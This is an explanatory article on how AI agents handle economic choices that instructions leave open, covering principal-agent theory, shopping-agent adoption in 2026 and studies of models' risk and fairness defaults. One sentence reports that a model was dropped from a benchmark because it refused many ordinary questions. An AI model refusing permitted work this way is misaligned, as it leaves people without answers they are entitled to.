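# Delegating economic decisions to AI agents: what happens when the instructions leave preferences open

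## What is delegated when an AI agent makes an economic decision

An AI agent is a software system, now usually built on a large language model, that pursues a goal without a person directing each step. Some agents take economic actions: they buy goods, negotiate prices, choose investments or assess loan applications. Such an agent acts for a person or firm, which economists call the principal. The instruction is everything the principal tells the agent beforehand, usually in a few written sentences. No instruction covers every trade-off. Tendencies the model learned in training determine how the agent handles the rest, and the result may not be what the principal wanted.

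### An offer for a car

Suppose the owner of a used car tells an agent to "get a good price". A buyer offers $19,500 now. If the agent holds out for more, there is a 60% chance of selling for $21,000 and a 40% chance of selling for $18,000, for an average of 0.6 × $21,000 + 0.4 × $18,000 = $19,800. The instruction doesn't specify whether the owner would take that risk for an extra $300 on average, so the agent has to decide.

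Either choice can be reasonable. An owner who has to pay off a $19,000 loan out of the proceeds has good reason to take the sure money, because holding out has a 40% chance of leaving her short. Economists would call her risk averse because she gives up some expected return for less uncertainty. A dealer who makes fifty such sales a year has good reason to hold out every time. If the sales are independent of one another, he ends the year $15,000 ahead on average, and behind only about 6% of the time. Both might type the same four-word instruction, so the agent's choice depends on the model's default preference, meaning how the model settles a trade-off that the instruction leaves open.

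Suppose the $18,000 is a standing offer from a dealership. It is then the owner's outside option, meaning what she gets if she and the buyer make no deal. Suppose also that the buyer, given the other cars he could buy, would pay at most $22,000 for this one. A deal between them then creates a surplus of $4,000, the total gain compared with both walking away, and the price only divides it. At $19,500 the owner gains $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. At $21,000 they gain $3,000 and $1,000. Because neither gains anything if the buyer leaves, holding out for $21,000 cuts the average surplus from $4,000 to $2,400, even though it raises the owner's average gain from $1,500 to $1,800. An owner selling to her neighbour's son might mind that. "Get a good price" doesn't specify whether the agent should make that trade-off, how long it should haggle, or whether it may bluff about other buyers.

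It isn't always obvious who the principal is. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, distinguishes the principal, on whose behalf an agent acts, from the delegator, who assigns it a task, and the owner, who keeps it running and can shut it down. The principal and delegator of a personal assistant are usually the same person, but the company that operates it is a separate party. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on how AI agents may affect markets, distinguish "bring-your-own" agents, which carry a user's wishes from site to site, from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers. They warn that bowling-shoe agents may steer purchases towards the platform's interest. The platform can therefore influence the choices that a user's instructions leave open.

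### Why no instruction is complete

Economists studied this problem in contracts between people long before language models handled sales. Two firms that sign a supply contract cannot list every strike, flood and new competitor that might affect it. Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore built a theory on that fact in 1986 and 1990. In their theory, much depends on residual control, the right to decide whatever the contract left open. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI decision support, combines this idea with Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal authority, the right to decide on paper, and real authority, which goes to whoever holds the information and takes the initiative. The owner of the car keeps formal authority throughout, since she can call the agent off whenever she likes. But she is asleep or at work during the minute when the offer is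 open, so the model exercises real authority.

One reason for the gaps is the number of contingencies. The buyer might offer $19,000 and a good bicycle, ask to pay in two instalments, or turn up with a mechanic who finds rust. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, argue that anticipating all such scenarios takes too much effort for anyone to do it. Some gaps are also deliberate. Shahidi and colleagues point out that people will use an agent only to get a better decision, or a similar or slightly worse one for far less effort. An owner who wrote a rule for every conceivable offer would save little effort, since she would have done most of the selling herself.

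The other reason is that people find many of their tastes hard to put into words. Shahidi and colleagues compare the two sides of a house sale. The seller mostly wants a high price and a quick sale, so an agent needs to know one trade-off. The buyer cares about the commute, the schools, the layout, the age of the building, the neighbourhood, the resale value and more, and would struggle to say how much of one she'd give up for another. They expect the number of such dimensions to be a main predictor of where people adopt agents. Annie Liang's 2025 model of "AI clones" shows how poorly delegation can work when there are many dimensions. As Hadfield and Koh summarize it in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the clones search an infinite population for a match but represent their humans with small errors. Once there are enough dimensions, a person does better by meeting just two others face to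 face than by using a clone.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield applied the theory to AI in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, first posted in 2018. They argued that a developer who writes a reward for an AI system is like someone drafting a contract, and will leave things out for the same reasons. Human contracts work as well as they do despite their gaps, they argued, because law and custom supply terms that nobody wrote. A human broker told to get a good price knows that this doesn't permit him to forge the service history, and a court will enforce that limit if he ignores it. They proposed research on how to build AI that can also use law and custom to fill gaps in its instructions.

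An agent built on a language model is incompletely specified at two stages. First, the developer cannot fully specify what the model should learn to value, and as Hadfield and Koh put it, "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". Then the principal writes an instruction that leaves trade-offs open. The agent resolves them based on the earlier, equally incomplete specification: text prediction, then training on human ratings or on a developer's written principles, then often a hidden prompt from the company that sells the agent. The car owner sees none of this. Language models are trained on a lot of text about custom and law, so they may fill many gaps sensibly. It is less clear that they can do so for her attitude to risk, because people differ in how much risk they accept and there is no custom to look up.

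### What the principal loses, and why

Let U be the principal's utility, a number that is higher the more she likes an outcome (for a gamble, the average over its possible outcomes). Let a* be the action that is best for her and a the action that the agent takes. The loss from delegation is then

U(a*) − U(a).

In 1976, Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined the residual loss as what the principal still loses after she has paid to monitor the agent and the agent has given its guarantees. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies this concept to AI agents and treats their permissions as adjustable by degree. Wider permissions save the principal checking work but increase what can go wrong.

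Suppose the owner with the loan would be equally happy with the gamble and with a sure $19,200. Her best action is to accept the $19,500. If the agent holds out, she loses the equivalent of $300 at the moment of the choice, whatever happens next. The gamble has a 60% chance of paying off. If it does, she receives $21,000 and is delighted, but the agent has still taken a risk she did not want.

The agent might hold out for any of three reasons. She may never have stated her preference, writing only "get a good price", and the model's default was to seek the highest average price. She may have stated it badly, writing "don't take the first offer" when she meant that the agent shouldn't accept a lowball, and the first offer happened to be $19,500. Or she may have stated it clearly, as "take any firm offer above $19,400", but the agent lacked the skill to carry it out. For example, it may have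 lost track of the figure in a long exchange or mistaken a firm offer for a tentative one.

A little more notation makes the division exact. Write a₁ for what a perfectly skilled agent would do if it took each sentence as the principal meant it and filled the silences with the model's default preferences. Write a₂ for what the same perfect agent would do with the sentences as they stand. The loss then splits into

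[U(a*) − U(a₁)] + [U(a₁) − U(a₂)] + [U(a₂) − U(a)],

where the brackets hold, in order, the cost of silence, the cost of bad wording and the cost of missing skill. Silence and wording together make up the preference gap, the part of the difference that comes from preferences. The brackets need not all be positive. An agent too clumsy to follow a bad instruction may stumble on the right action, in which case its lack of skill cancels some of the damage.

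Other authors divide the loss slightly differently. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish the principal's "articulation limits", which cover both silence and bad wording, from the agent's "synthesis limits", which cover misreading and invention and so mostly belong under skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists a specification gap, an information gap and hidden action. In an information gap, the agent relies on a vendor's page that the principal never sees and would have dismissed. An agent lacks a skill if it believes a bad vendor's page. With hidden action, the principal sees the forty orders that the agent placed but not how it arrived at them. This is mainly a reason why losses of every kind go unnoticed.

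None of this requires an agent with interests of its own. In the textbook case, by contrast, the agent knows what the principal wants but would rather do less work, so the principal pays a commission. AI agents get no utility from money, as Shahidi and colleagues note, so a commission would not help the car owner. This removes both the problem of shirking and its usual remedy. But an incomplete instruction can still leave the outcome to a model's unknown objectives, a danger that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) call specification hazard in *Agentic Interactions*.

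The formula compares results for the principal, which is the right measure because an agent can serve her well without resembling her. Thomas Schelling observed in 1960 that a bargainer may gain by sending a delegate whose incentives differ from her own, and Hadfield and Koh say that the common advice in the later literature is to send somebody less desperate for a deal. An anxious seller could do better with an agent that the buyer knows to be stubborn, because the buyer may then concede. So a finding that a model is bolder or more patient than its user does not by itself show that the user has lost anything.

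### Telling the sources apart

An outside observer who sees only that an agent declined $19,500 can't tell whether the instructions omitted the owner's preference or worded it badly, or whether the agent lacked skill. The final price doesn't reveal which, because a choice that was wrong for the owner will still usually bring in $21,000.

Wahba (2026) reports in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* that the card network Visa tested 22 personal agents in the autumn of 2026 by having them shop for a TV, a laptop and a hair appliance. Each agent made 15 shopping trips, 330 in all, and only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or even a suggestion that suited the shopper. Many agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or didn't know what to ask, such as whether the TV had to work for gaming. The success rate doesn't show whether shoppers left such preferences unstated, stated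 them too vaguely, or said enough for a better agent to infer them. Better wording helps only if the shopper's wording caused the failure, and a more capable model does little for a shopper who never mentioned gaming.

Some failures are visible without knowing anything about the principal. If the agent sells the car for $17,500 while the dealership's $18,000 offer stands, it has done worse for anyone who prefers more money, and the failure can be attributed to a lack of skill. Most interesting choices can't be judged this way. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) points out that when ends conflict, no choice is correct in the abstract, and that a model can reason well without having stable preferences. All twelve models whose risk attitudes the paper estimated were risk averse, to differing degrees. A capability test has an answer key, but the right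 response to the car offer depends on the owner's preferences.

An experimenter who wants to divide up the loss therefore has to know U independently of anything the agent does. One method is to assign it, by telling a participant that the car is worth $18,000 to her and paying her whatever the agent gets above that. This fixes what the car is worth to her, but not her attitude to risk or to fairness towards the buyer. To learn those, the experimenter has to ask her (her stated preferences) or watch her make similar choices for real money (her revealed preferences), and the two do not always agree. Once U is known, the experimenter can change one thing at a time. The agent first gets a full and accurate account of the preferences, so any remaining loss is due to its lack of skill. The experimenter then replaces that account with the participant's own words, and the added loss comes from the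 instruction. Comparing the trade-offs her words address with those they leave out shows how much of the added loss comes from bad wording and how much from preferences she didn't state.

Studies that skip this step can still be useful, but they measure something else. For example, Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) sums up research on negotiating agents as finding that some strike much better bargains than others. The better bargains may reflect skill, a willingness to take risks that happened to work out, or both.

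### How far delegation has come in 2026

Asking an AI for shopping advice is now common, but letting it pay is still unusual. *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (Bisaha, 2026) cites a National Retail Federation figure that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their shopping over the Black Friday weekend. Wahba reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them.

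The sums are correspondingly small. Konrad (2026), in *Data*, reports that the payment processor Stripe had connected about 200 agents to their users' money through its Link wallet by October. Stripe recorded $20 million in agents' orders between Black Friday and Cyber Monday. Landymore (2026), in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping*, compares this with the $40 billion in total payments that Stripe processed over the same days in 2025. That is about one dollar in two thousand. Stripe's count misses agents that pay by other means, so the whole market is larger, but it probably isn't booming.

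Forter's *Agentic BFCM* (2026) reports that agents placed 197 times as many orders on the fraud-prevention company's network in the five days to November 30 as in the 2025 peak season. Agents' average order over the peak season was $218, compared with $98 for purchases that people made directly. Forter sells services to the merchants concerned, and the growth multiple is so large mostly because the base was near zero. The order size is more informative, if it holds up, because it suggests that people aren't using agents only for small everyday purchases.

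Retailers disagree about whether to allow outside agents. QVC, the shopping channel, lets them complete purchases, while Amazon blocks them and builds its own, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026). The contract between the user and the platform is therefore also incomplete. *Delegation Rights* (2026) models it as a contest over residual control of the user's account. If the platform can veto any agent, users and agent makers invest too little in delegation. If users have an unconditional right to send one, agent makers may neglect the security problems and congestion that others suffer. As a compromise, the paper proposes protecting only agents that meet verifiable standards.

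The evidence on procurement is much weaker. A Visa survey, cited in TinyFish's *When Both Sides of the Table Are Bots*, found that 53% of US businesses would let AI agents negotiate prices or terms with other agents. The survey measured willingness rather than actual use, and Visa has a commercial interest because it wants to process the payments.

Most of the financial uses that Buchanan and Foster name stop short of giving AI full authority. Models digest the information that determines lending outcomes and advise households on saving and investing. Delegation in finance also often goes through a human intermediary. *Multi-Agent AI as a Nested Principal-Agent Problem in Private Wealth Management* (2026) examines this arrangement in Switzerland, Germany and Austria, where the client is the manager's principal and the manager is the AI system's principal. The client may not disclose all her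 circumstances, and the manager may pass on only part of what she does disclose, so the instruction that reaches the system can contain both people's omissions. The paper proposes a design that defines a good outcome separately for the client and the manager and sends unresolved conflicts back to a human, but it reports no deployment.

Economists expect much more than this. The title of the chapter by Shahidi and colleagues alludes to Ronald Coase, who argued in 1937 that the costs of using a market (finding prices, negotiating, writing contracts and checking compliance) explain much about how firms and markets are organized. Agents could do most of that work at very little cost. Shahidi and colleagues predict that agents will catch on first where people already hire human go-betweens or rely on matching platforms, because the stakes are high, the options are many or the other side knows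 more. Examples include real estate, used cars, insurance, business procurement and some kinds of investment. Because an agent also costs little to run, it can bargain with many sellers at once and for months. Shahidi and colleagues weigh these gains against congestion, as when agents flood employers with job applications, and against the risk that sellers make their prices harder to compare. They leave the net effect on welfare open.

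Small orders in 2026 are weak evidence against a forecast about what happens once agents are good and trusted. The preference gap is a harder problem for the optimistic version, because it need not shrink as agents spread. Hadfield and Koh work out how it would affect a market. At given prices, people end up with somewhat the wrong goods, as if they had made mistakes themselves. Prices may also stop reflecting what people want, though this second effect disappears if each consumer is small and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero. Independence is doubtful when many agents run on the same model. If a million car owners use such agents, the agents share the model's default attitude to risk and err in the same direction where the owners' instructions leave the question open.

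## The risk attitudes models bring to open choices

If a million agents share one model's attitude to risk, it matters what that attitude is and whether it is steady. In June 2026 Buchanan and Foster measured a model's attitude to risk with a very simple decision. They told the model that it had two options for its annual financial portfolio and asked for the letter of the one it preferred. Each option came with an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely actual returns scatter around the expected one. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", so the next thing the model wrote was its choice. The prompt did not specify how much risk was acceptable.

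### How a model picks a letter

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Before each one it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, then

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

and the software draws the next token at random with these probabilities. The number τ is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the draw is. Suppose the logit of "A" is one unit above that of "B" and no other token has a real chance. At a temperature of 1 the model answers A 73% of the time, and at 0.2 it does so more than 99% of the time.

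Economists have used the softmax formula to model people's choices since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden developed the conditional logit. For a commuter choosing between the bus and the car, each option has a systematic utility, which depends on things like fare and travel time, plus a random part that the economist can't see. The commuter takes the option with the higher total. If the random parts are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the probability of each choice is exactly the softmax of the systematic utilities.

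The total utility of token i is uᵢ + τεᵢ, where εᵢ is its Gumbel draw. Token i wins if εⱼ < (uᵢ − uⱼ)/τ + εᵢ for every other token j. A Gumbel draw falls below x with probability exp(−exp(−x)), so for a given εᵢ, the chance that token i beats all the others is a product of such terms. Averaging that product over εᵢ gives the integral of exp(−Kt) from zero to infinity, where K = Σⱼ exp((uⱼ − uᵢ)/τ) and the sum includes token i. The integral equals 1/K, which is the softmax probability of token i.

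An economist studying commuters sees only their choices and has to infer their utilities, whereas a researcher studying an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal parameters, can read the logits directly. The equivalence doesn't establish that a model has preferences, because it holds for any softmax, even if the model picks letters without regard to the portfolios. Researchers need experiments to find out whether the logits behave like utilities.

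### Putting a number on caution

To turn logits into an attitude to risk, Buchanan and Foster assume that the value of a portfolio is

V = μ − βR, with R = σ² + μ²,

where μ is the expected return in percent and σ the standard deviation. R is the average of the squared return. The formula is what expected utility comes to if a return of x is worth x − βx². At β = 0 only the expected return counts. A positive β means risk aversion, and a negative one a taste for risk.

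The reason for using such a simple utility function is technical. With some more common functions, the difference in utility between two gambles shrinks towards zero as risk aversion rises, so in a random utility model an extremely cautious chooser can appear to choose at random. With x − βx², the difference changes steadily with β. The drawback is that utility peaks at x = 1/(2β) and then falls, so a chooser with β = 0.0114 would rather gain 44% than 50%. For this reason, β is best read as a summary of choices among portfolios like those in the experiment.

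The logit gap between the two letters is then

u_A − u_B = α + κ(μ_A − μ_B) − κβ(R_A − R_B).

κ measures how strongly a difference in value affects the logits, and α is any advantage a portfolio gets from being listed first. To remove α, the researchers asked every question twice with the portfolios swapped and took half the difference between the two gaps. They then regressed the result on the differences in μ and R, which gives slopes of κ and −κβ. Dividing the second slope by the first and changing the sign gives β.

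They did this for seven open-weight models, with 680 pairs of portfolios. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not disclose the internals of their commercial models, so the researchers instead recorded the answers of five of those models to 400 pairs, each shown in both orders, with 20 queries per menu. A logistic regression on the share of A answers yields the same two slopes divided by the temperature, which cancels in the ratio of the slopes. All the portfolios had expected returns between 2% and 18% and standard deviations between 10% and 55%. For these estimates the researchers left out pairs in which one portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation, because choosing between them involves no trade-off between return and risk.

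### Where two models part

Suppose portfolio A returns 8% with a standard deviation of 15%, and B returns 12% with a standard deviation of 30%. Then R is 225 + 64 = 289 for A and 900 + 144 = 1,044 for B. B's return is 4 points higher and its R is 755 higher, so B has the higher value if β is below 4/755, or about 0.0053.

Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) has an estimated β of 0.0031 and chooses B. Ministral 3 (8B), from the French company Mistral, has an estimated β of 0.0114 and chooses A. Under the formula, B is equivalent to a guaranteed return of 9.1% for Qwen, and A to 7.3%. For Ministral, A is equivalent to a guaranteed 5.0% and B to only 0.1%, even though B's expected return is 12%.

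All twelve estimates of β are positive:

| Model | β | κ | Higher-valued portfolio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.31 | B |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.63 | B |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.004 | 0.39 | B |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.004 | 0.49 | B |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.004 | 1.04 | B |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 1.48 | B |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.16 | B |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 0.005 | 0.28 | too close to tell |
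| GPT-4o | 0.007 | 0.38 | A |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.25 | A |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.04 | A |
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.10 | A |

The last column describes what a model does at a temperature near zero. At a temperature of 1, κ matters a good deal. Leaving aside any effect of position, the estimates imply that Qwen 3 (8B) picks B, the risky portfolio, about 63% of the time, while Ministral picks it about 39% of the time and Llama 3.1 (8B) close to 50%.

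### Six tests of consistency

A β is useful only if the choices behind it are consistent. Buchanan and Foster turned six textbook requirements for consistency into scores between 0 and 1.

Completeness requires the model to answer with one of the letters offered. Ten of the twelve models put at least 96% of their probability on those letters, but Llama 3.1 (70B) put about a quarter of its probability on other tokens. Monotonicity requires the model to favour a portfolio with a higher return and less risk, and every model did so every time. Continuity requires the model to pass through a point of indifference as one portfolio changes gradually from worse than a reference portfolio to better. Every model also scored 1.000 on this test.

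A model's preferences are transitive if, whenever it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Someone with circular preferences can lose money without limit, because a counterparty can keep charging a small fee for each swap around the circle. Eleven models scored at least 0.957 on transitivity. Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.857, so about one in seven of its preference chains were circular.

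The models did poorly on the two remaining tests. The reflexivity test gives the same portfolio two letters, so each letter should get half the probability. Nine models scored below 0.1, meaning they gave one letter at least 95%. The test for independence of irrelevant alternatives adds a third portfolio that is worse than the other two, which should leave the odds between those two unchanged. Scores ranged from 0.92 for Llama 3.1 (8B), where the odds changed by about 17%, down to 0.12 for Gemma 4, where they changed about fifteenfold.

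Both indices fall as κ rises, because the same inconsistency, measured in points of return, produces a bigger logit gap in a more decisive model. The scores therefore don't rank the models by how inconsistent they are. Llama 3.1 (8B) has the best score on both tests and by far the lowest κ, so its good scores are partly a result of its weak preferences.

Buchanan and Foster regard the reflexivity failure as economically harmless, since it makes no difference which of two identical portfolios a model takes. Results in their appendix suggest that the underlying bias is less harmless. They counted how often the seven open-weight models chose the same menu position when the order of the two portfolios was reversed. This happened in none of the 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio was better on both risk and return, in 14% of those that involved a trade-off between the two, and in 42% of those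 where the formula rated the portfolios equal.

Qwen 3 (14B), for example, gives the first option an average bonus of 1.38 logits, equivalent to about 2.2 points of expected return. Its preference for B in the example above is only 0.95 logits. On these averages, it chooses whichever portfolio comes first, safe or risky. A website that decides the order of its offers could therefore influence how much risk such an agent takes.

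### The same choice in other words

The appendix also reports β for variations of the prompt. One version laid the numbers out compactly, almost as a table. Another replaced some words with neutral synonyms, such as "select" for "choose". For four of the models, the researchers also tried a prompt that required an explanation before the answer.

| Model | Original | Compact | Synonyms | Explanation first |
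|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 (8B) | 0.0114 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0065 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.0091 | 0.0002 | 0.0058 | 0.0050 |
| Gemma 2 (9B) | 0.0079 | 0.0065 | 0.0051 | 0.0097 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.0048 | 0.0050 | 0.0032 | – |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.0045 | 0.0044 | 0.0050 | – |
| Qwen 3 (14B) | 0.0033 | 0.0039 | 0.0021 | – |
| Qwen 3 (8B) | 0.0031 | 0.0033 | 0.0036 | 0.0039 |

With either rewording, Ministral, the most cautious of the twelve models, drops below the 0.0053 cutoff and takes the risky portfolio. Tidying the layout moves Llama 3.1 (8B) from second most cautious to nearly indifferent to risk. Its β changes about sixtyfold, while the spread across all the models under the original prompt is less than fourfold. Gemma 4's β barely changes. Redrawing the pairs of portfolios at random changed no model's β by more than about 12%, so the wording seems to matter far more than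 the selection of pairs.

Every estimate in the table is positive, so some risk aversion remains. But the size of β seems to depend on both the model and the prompt, so a principal who looked up her model's β in a published list could be badly misled.

Asking for an explanation didn't remove the position bias. In Llama 3.1 (8B), the advantage of the first position grew from the equivalent of 4.5 to 14 points of return, and in Qwen 3 (8B), the advantage moved to the second position.

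The language of the prompt can also affect the risk attitudes a model shows. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (2025) compared survey respondents' answers with answers simulated by OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-mini. Both models were more risk averse than the respondents, GPT-4o more so than o1-mini, and the estimates changed significantly between English and Chinese.

### Models that reason first

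All twelve models that Buchanan and Foster tested answered with a single token, without reasoning first. Many agents now run on reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. These models behave differently.

*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) compares how 20 models and 360 people in the United States chose between the same three pairs of gambles. The study varied the order, the framing as gains or losses, and whether the model had to explain its choices. The models fell into two groups. The choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, correlated at 0.86 or more with those of an imaginary chooser who always takes the higher average payoff. For conversational models such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the correlation was below 0.5, and their choices shifted with order and framing. The people's choices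 correlated at only 0.14, probably largely because these gambles brought out the ways people depart from choosing the higher average payoff.

Training appears to cause the split. In pairs of open models that differ mainly in whether they were trained for mathematical reasoning, the reasoning version consistently behaved more like a payoff maximizer. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found much the same in models whose thinking mode can be switched on and off. With thinking off, the chance of choosing an option often hardly depended on how much better its average payoff was.

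Real agents, however, are seldom told the probabilities. Ge and colleagues also presented the gambles as lists of 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the model had to work out the odds. With these lists, every leading model's choices moved away from those of the payoff maximizer. The reasoning models mostly moved a little and the conversational models a lot, but several of the smaller open reasoning models also moved a lot.

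The most recent measurements come from *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026), a study by the research organization Rethink Priorities. It measured each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the model treats as equal to a gamble. When the gamble is an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing and the sure amounts rise one token at a time, a risk-neutral chooser scores about 9.5. GPT-4.1 scored 7.57, GPT-5.1 scored 9.29 and GPT-5.6 scored 9.49. In six of the seven model families compared across generations, the newer model chose the option with the lower average payoff less often.

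Older models could also calculate expected values. Mikaelson and colleagues had two other models classify the explanations for 13,538 choices that went against the option with the higher expected value. In most model families, nearly every such explanation stated an expected value, and it was rarely wrong. Newer models gave the scenario less weight. Among answers that chose the higher expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% in GPT-4o to 93% in GPT-5.6. A model's explanation may not reveal what drove its choice, but this evidence suggests that the models' preferences changed more than their skill.

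Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is the exception among the newest models, as it was strongly risk averse in six of thirteen realistic scenarios. It was also the least consistent of the four leading models in the rewording test. Changing how the options appeared moved its certainty equivalent by up to 1.46 tokens, compared with at most 0.19 for GPT-5.6. The researchers left its successor, Opus 5.5, out of the comparison because it refused too many questions, including a third of those about human scenarios.

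Buchanan and Foster's finding may still hold for investment decisions, despite the move towards risk neutrality. The one realistic scenario that also made GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash strongly cautious was an investment decision for a teachers' pension fund. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that the training data contain a lot of specific advice about prudent investing. If so, portfolio questions trigger a habit specific to finance, and the risk aversion in the twelve models may be a poor guide to how they would buy a laptop or haggle over a car.

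Even models that nearly always choose the option with the higher average payoff can lean slightly towards safety when the averages are equal. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) reports how often seven models chose a gamble over a sure payoff. GPT-5.2 gambled 99% of the time when the gamble's average payoff was higher, 3% when it was lower and 28% when it was the same. Six of the seven models gambled less than 40% of the time when the averages were equal.

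### From one task to another

Principals will usually want to try an agent on small decisions first, but results from Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that such a trial can mislead them about how the agent handles large stakes. They offered models gambles that paid either half or one and a half times the average payout, and raised that average from $10 to $10 million. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk neutral at $10, but at $10 million it would give up about 8% of the average for certainty. That share rose from about 5% to 15% for Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, and from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, which would accept a sure $7.6 million instead of the $10 million gamble. Two smaller open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk neutral throughout.

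A model's risk attitude can also depend on whom it is choosing for. The researchers asked nine models to play for themselves, for another AI or for a human whose preferences they had to estimate, and five were more cautious for the human. Moonshot's Kimi K3 valued a gamble averaging 10 tokens at 9.6 for itself and 7.8 for a person, while GPT-5.6 Sol gave the same answer in all three cases. For the five more cautious models, the default is partly a guess about what people are like, which may suit the average principal but be wrong for a particular one.

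Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested whether an attitude to risk carries over between quite different tasks. Six models and 100 people steered a drone through wind and obstacles, assigned urgency levels to patients, and divided money among investments. Participants rated the danger before acting, except in the drone task, where they rated it afterwards. The researchers then measured how boldly participants acted at a given rating. This separates a model that misjudges a risk, which is a lack of skill, from one that sees the risk and accepts it.

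Five of the six models ranked in the same order, from most cautious to boldest, in all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest in the drone task and the most cautious in the medical and financial tasks. Sun and colleagues treat it as an exception, but excluding a model after seeing the results makes the pattern look more consistent than it is. With all six models included, the medical and financial rankings still match exactly. The rank correlation between the drone task and either of the others is 0.33, which is no better than chance with six models.

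The models' risk attitudes also clustered near the human average and spanned a much narrower range than the people's, though six models would be expected to span a narrower range than 100 people. If the pattern holds, very cautious and very bold principals will have trouble finding a model whose default risk attitude suits them.

The easiest way to learn a model's risk attitude is to ask it, but its answers may not predict its actions. On the investor questionnaires in *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026), GPT scored as moderately aggressive, Gemini as moderate and Llama as more conservative. Prompting can easily change such scores. In *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025), prompts that called for caution or aggression shifted them clearly in the requested direction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) reviews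 earlier experiments and finds at best a weak link between what models report about their risk-taking and what they do. The link disappears when the questionnaire and the task take place in separate sessions. People show a similar gap between how they describe their risk-taking and how they act.

A model's general level of caution may not even be the main factor for the owner of the used car. Suppose her agent would give up 10% of the average to avoid a gamble that swings 50% either way. The outcomes for her car are much closer together. By the usual approximation, the amount an agent would give up to avoid a gamble grows with the variance, so this agent would give up only about $45 to avoid the gamble on her car. It would therefore turn down the $19,500 and hold out for an average of $19,800. The owner with the loan would give up $600, so she would accept the $19,500, but the agent has no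 information about her loan.

Mentioning the loan might well change the agent's choice. When Mikaelson and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a low outcome had a definite consequence, such as the seizure of a bank, the choices were cautious and hardly changed with any rewording. When the low outcome was only a smaller number, the choices were cautious under some phrasings but not others.

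## How models share, wait and spend when not told how

A model's default preferences also affect how it divides a surplus, how long it waits for a better offer and which extras it pays for. Researchers have measured these defaults with games about dividing money, a simulated job search and hotel bookings.

### Two games and a formula

In the dictator game, one player has a sum of money, such as $100, and decides how much of it to give to a stranger, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the stranger can refuse the offer, and then neither player gets anything. A player who cares only about money gives nothing in the dictator game. In the ultimatum game, that player offers the smallest possible amount if they expect the stranger to care only about money too.

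Most people are more generous than that. People give away about 28% on average in dictator games, and proposers in ultimatum games usually offer 40% to 50%. Models can be even more generous. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama 3.1 (8B) gave away 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt.

Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed a simple explanation of human generosity in 1999. If a player gets x and the other player gets y, the first player's utility is

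u = x − e·max(y − x, 0) − g·max(x − y, 0).

The weight e measures envy, the dislike of having less than others, and g measures guilt, the dislike of having more. Someone with both weights at zero cares only about her own money.

A dictator who gives away s dollars, up to $50, keeps 100 − s and is ahead by 100 − 2s. Her utility is therefore

u = (100 − s) − g(100 − 2s) = 100(1 − g) + (2g − 1)s.

Until the split is even, each dollar she gives changes her utility by 2g − 1. If g is above one half, she gives until the split is even and then stops, because each further dollar would lower her utility by 1 + 2e. If g is below one half, she keeps everything. A small difference in guilt can therefore greatly change how much she gives. With a guilt weight of 0.45 she gives nothing, and with 0.55 she gives $50.

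An agent with a guilt weight of 0.55 splits the $100 evenly, so a principal who wanted as much money as possible loses $50. Conversely, a principal whose guilt weight is 0.8 values an even split at 50 and the whole $100 at only 20, so an agent that keeps everything leaves her worse off by the equivalent of $30.

In an ultimatum game over $100, envy can lead a responder to refuse a low offer. If she accepts s dollars, with s below 50, her utility is s − e(100 − 2s), where e is the weight she puts on envy. Refusing gives her zero, so she accepts if s is at least 100e/(1 + 2e), which is $25 when e is 0.5. A proposer who knows this and wants the most money offers $25 and keeps $75.

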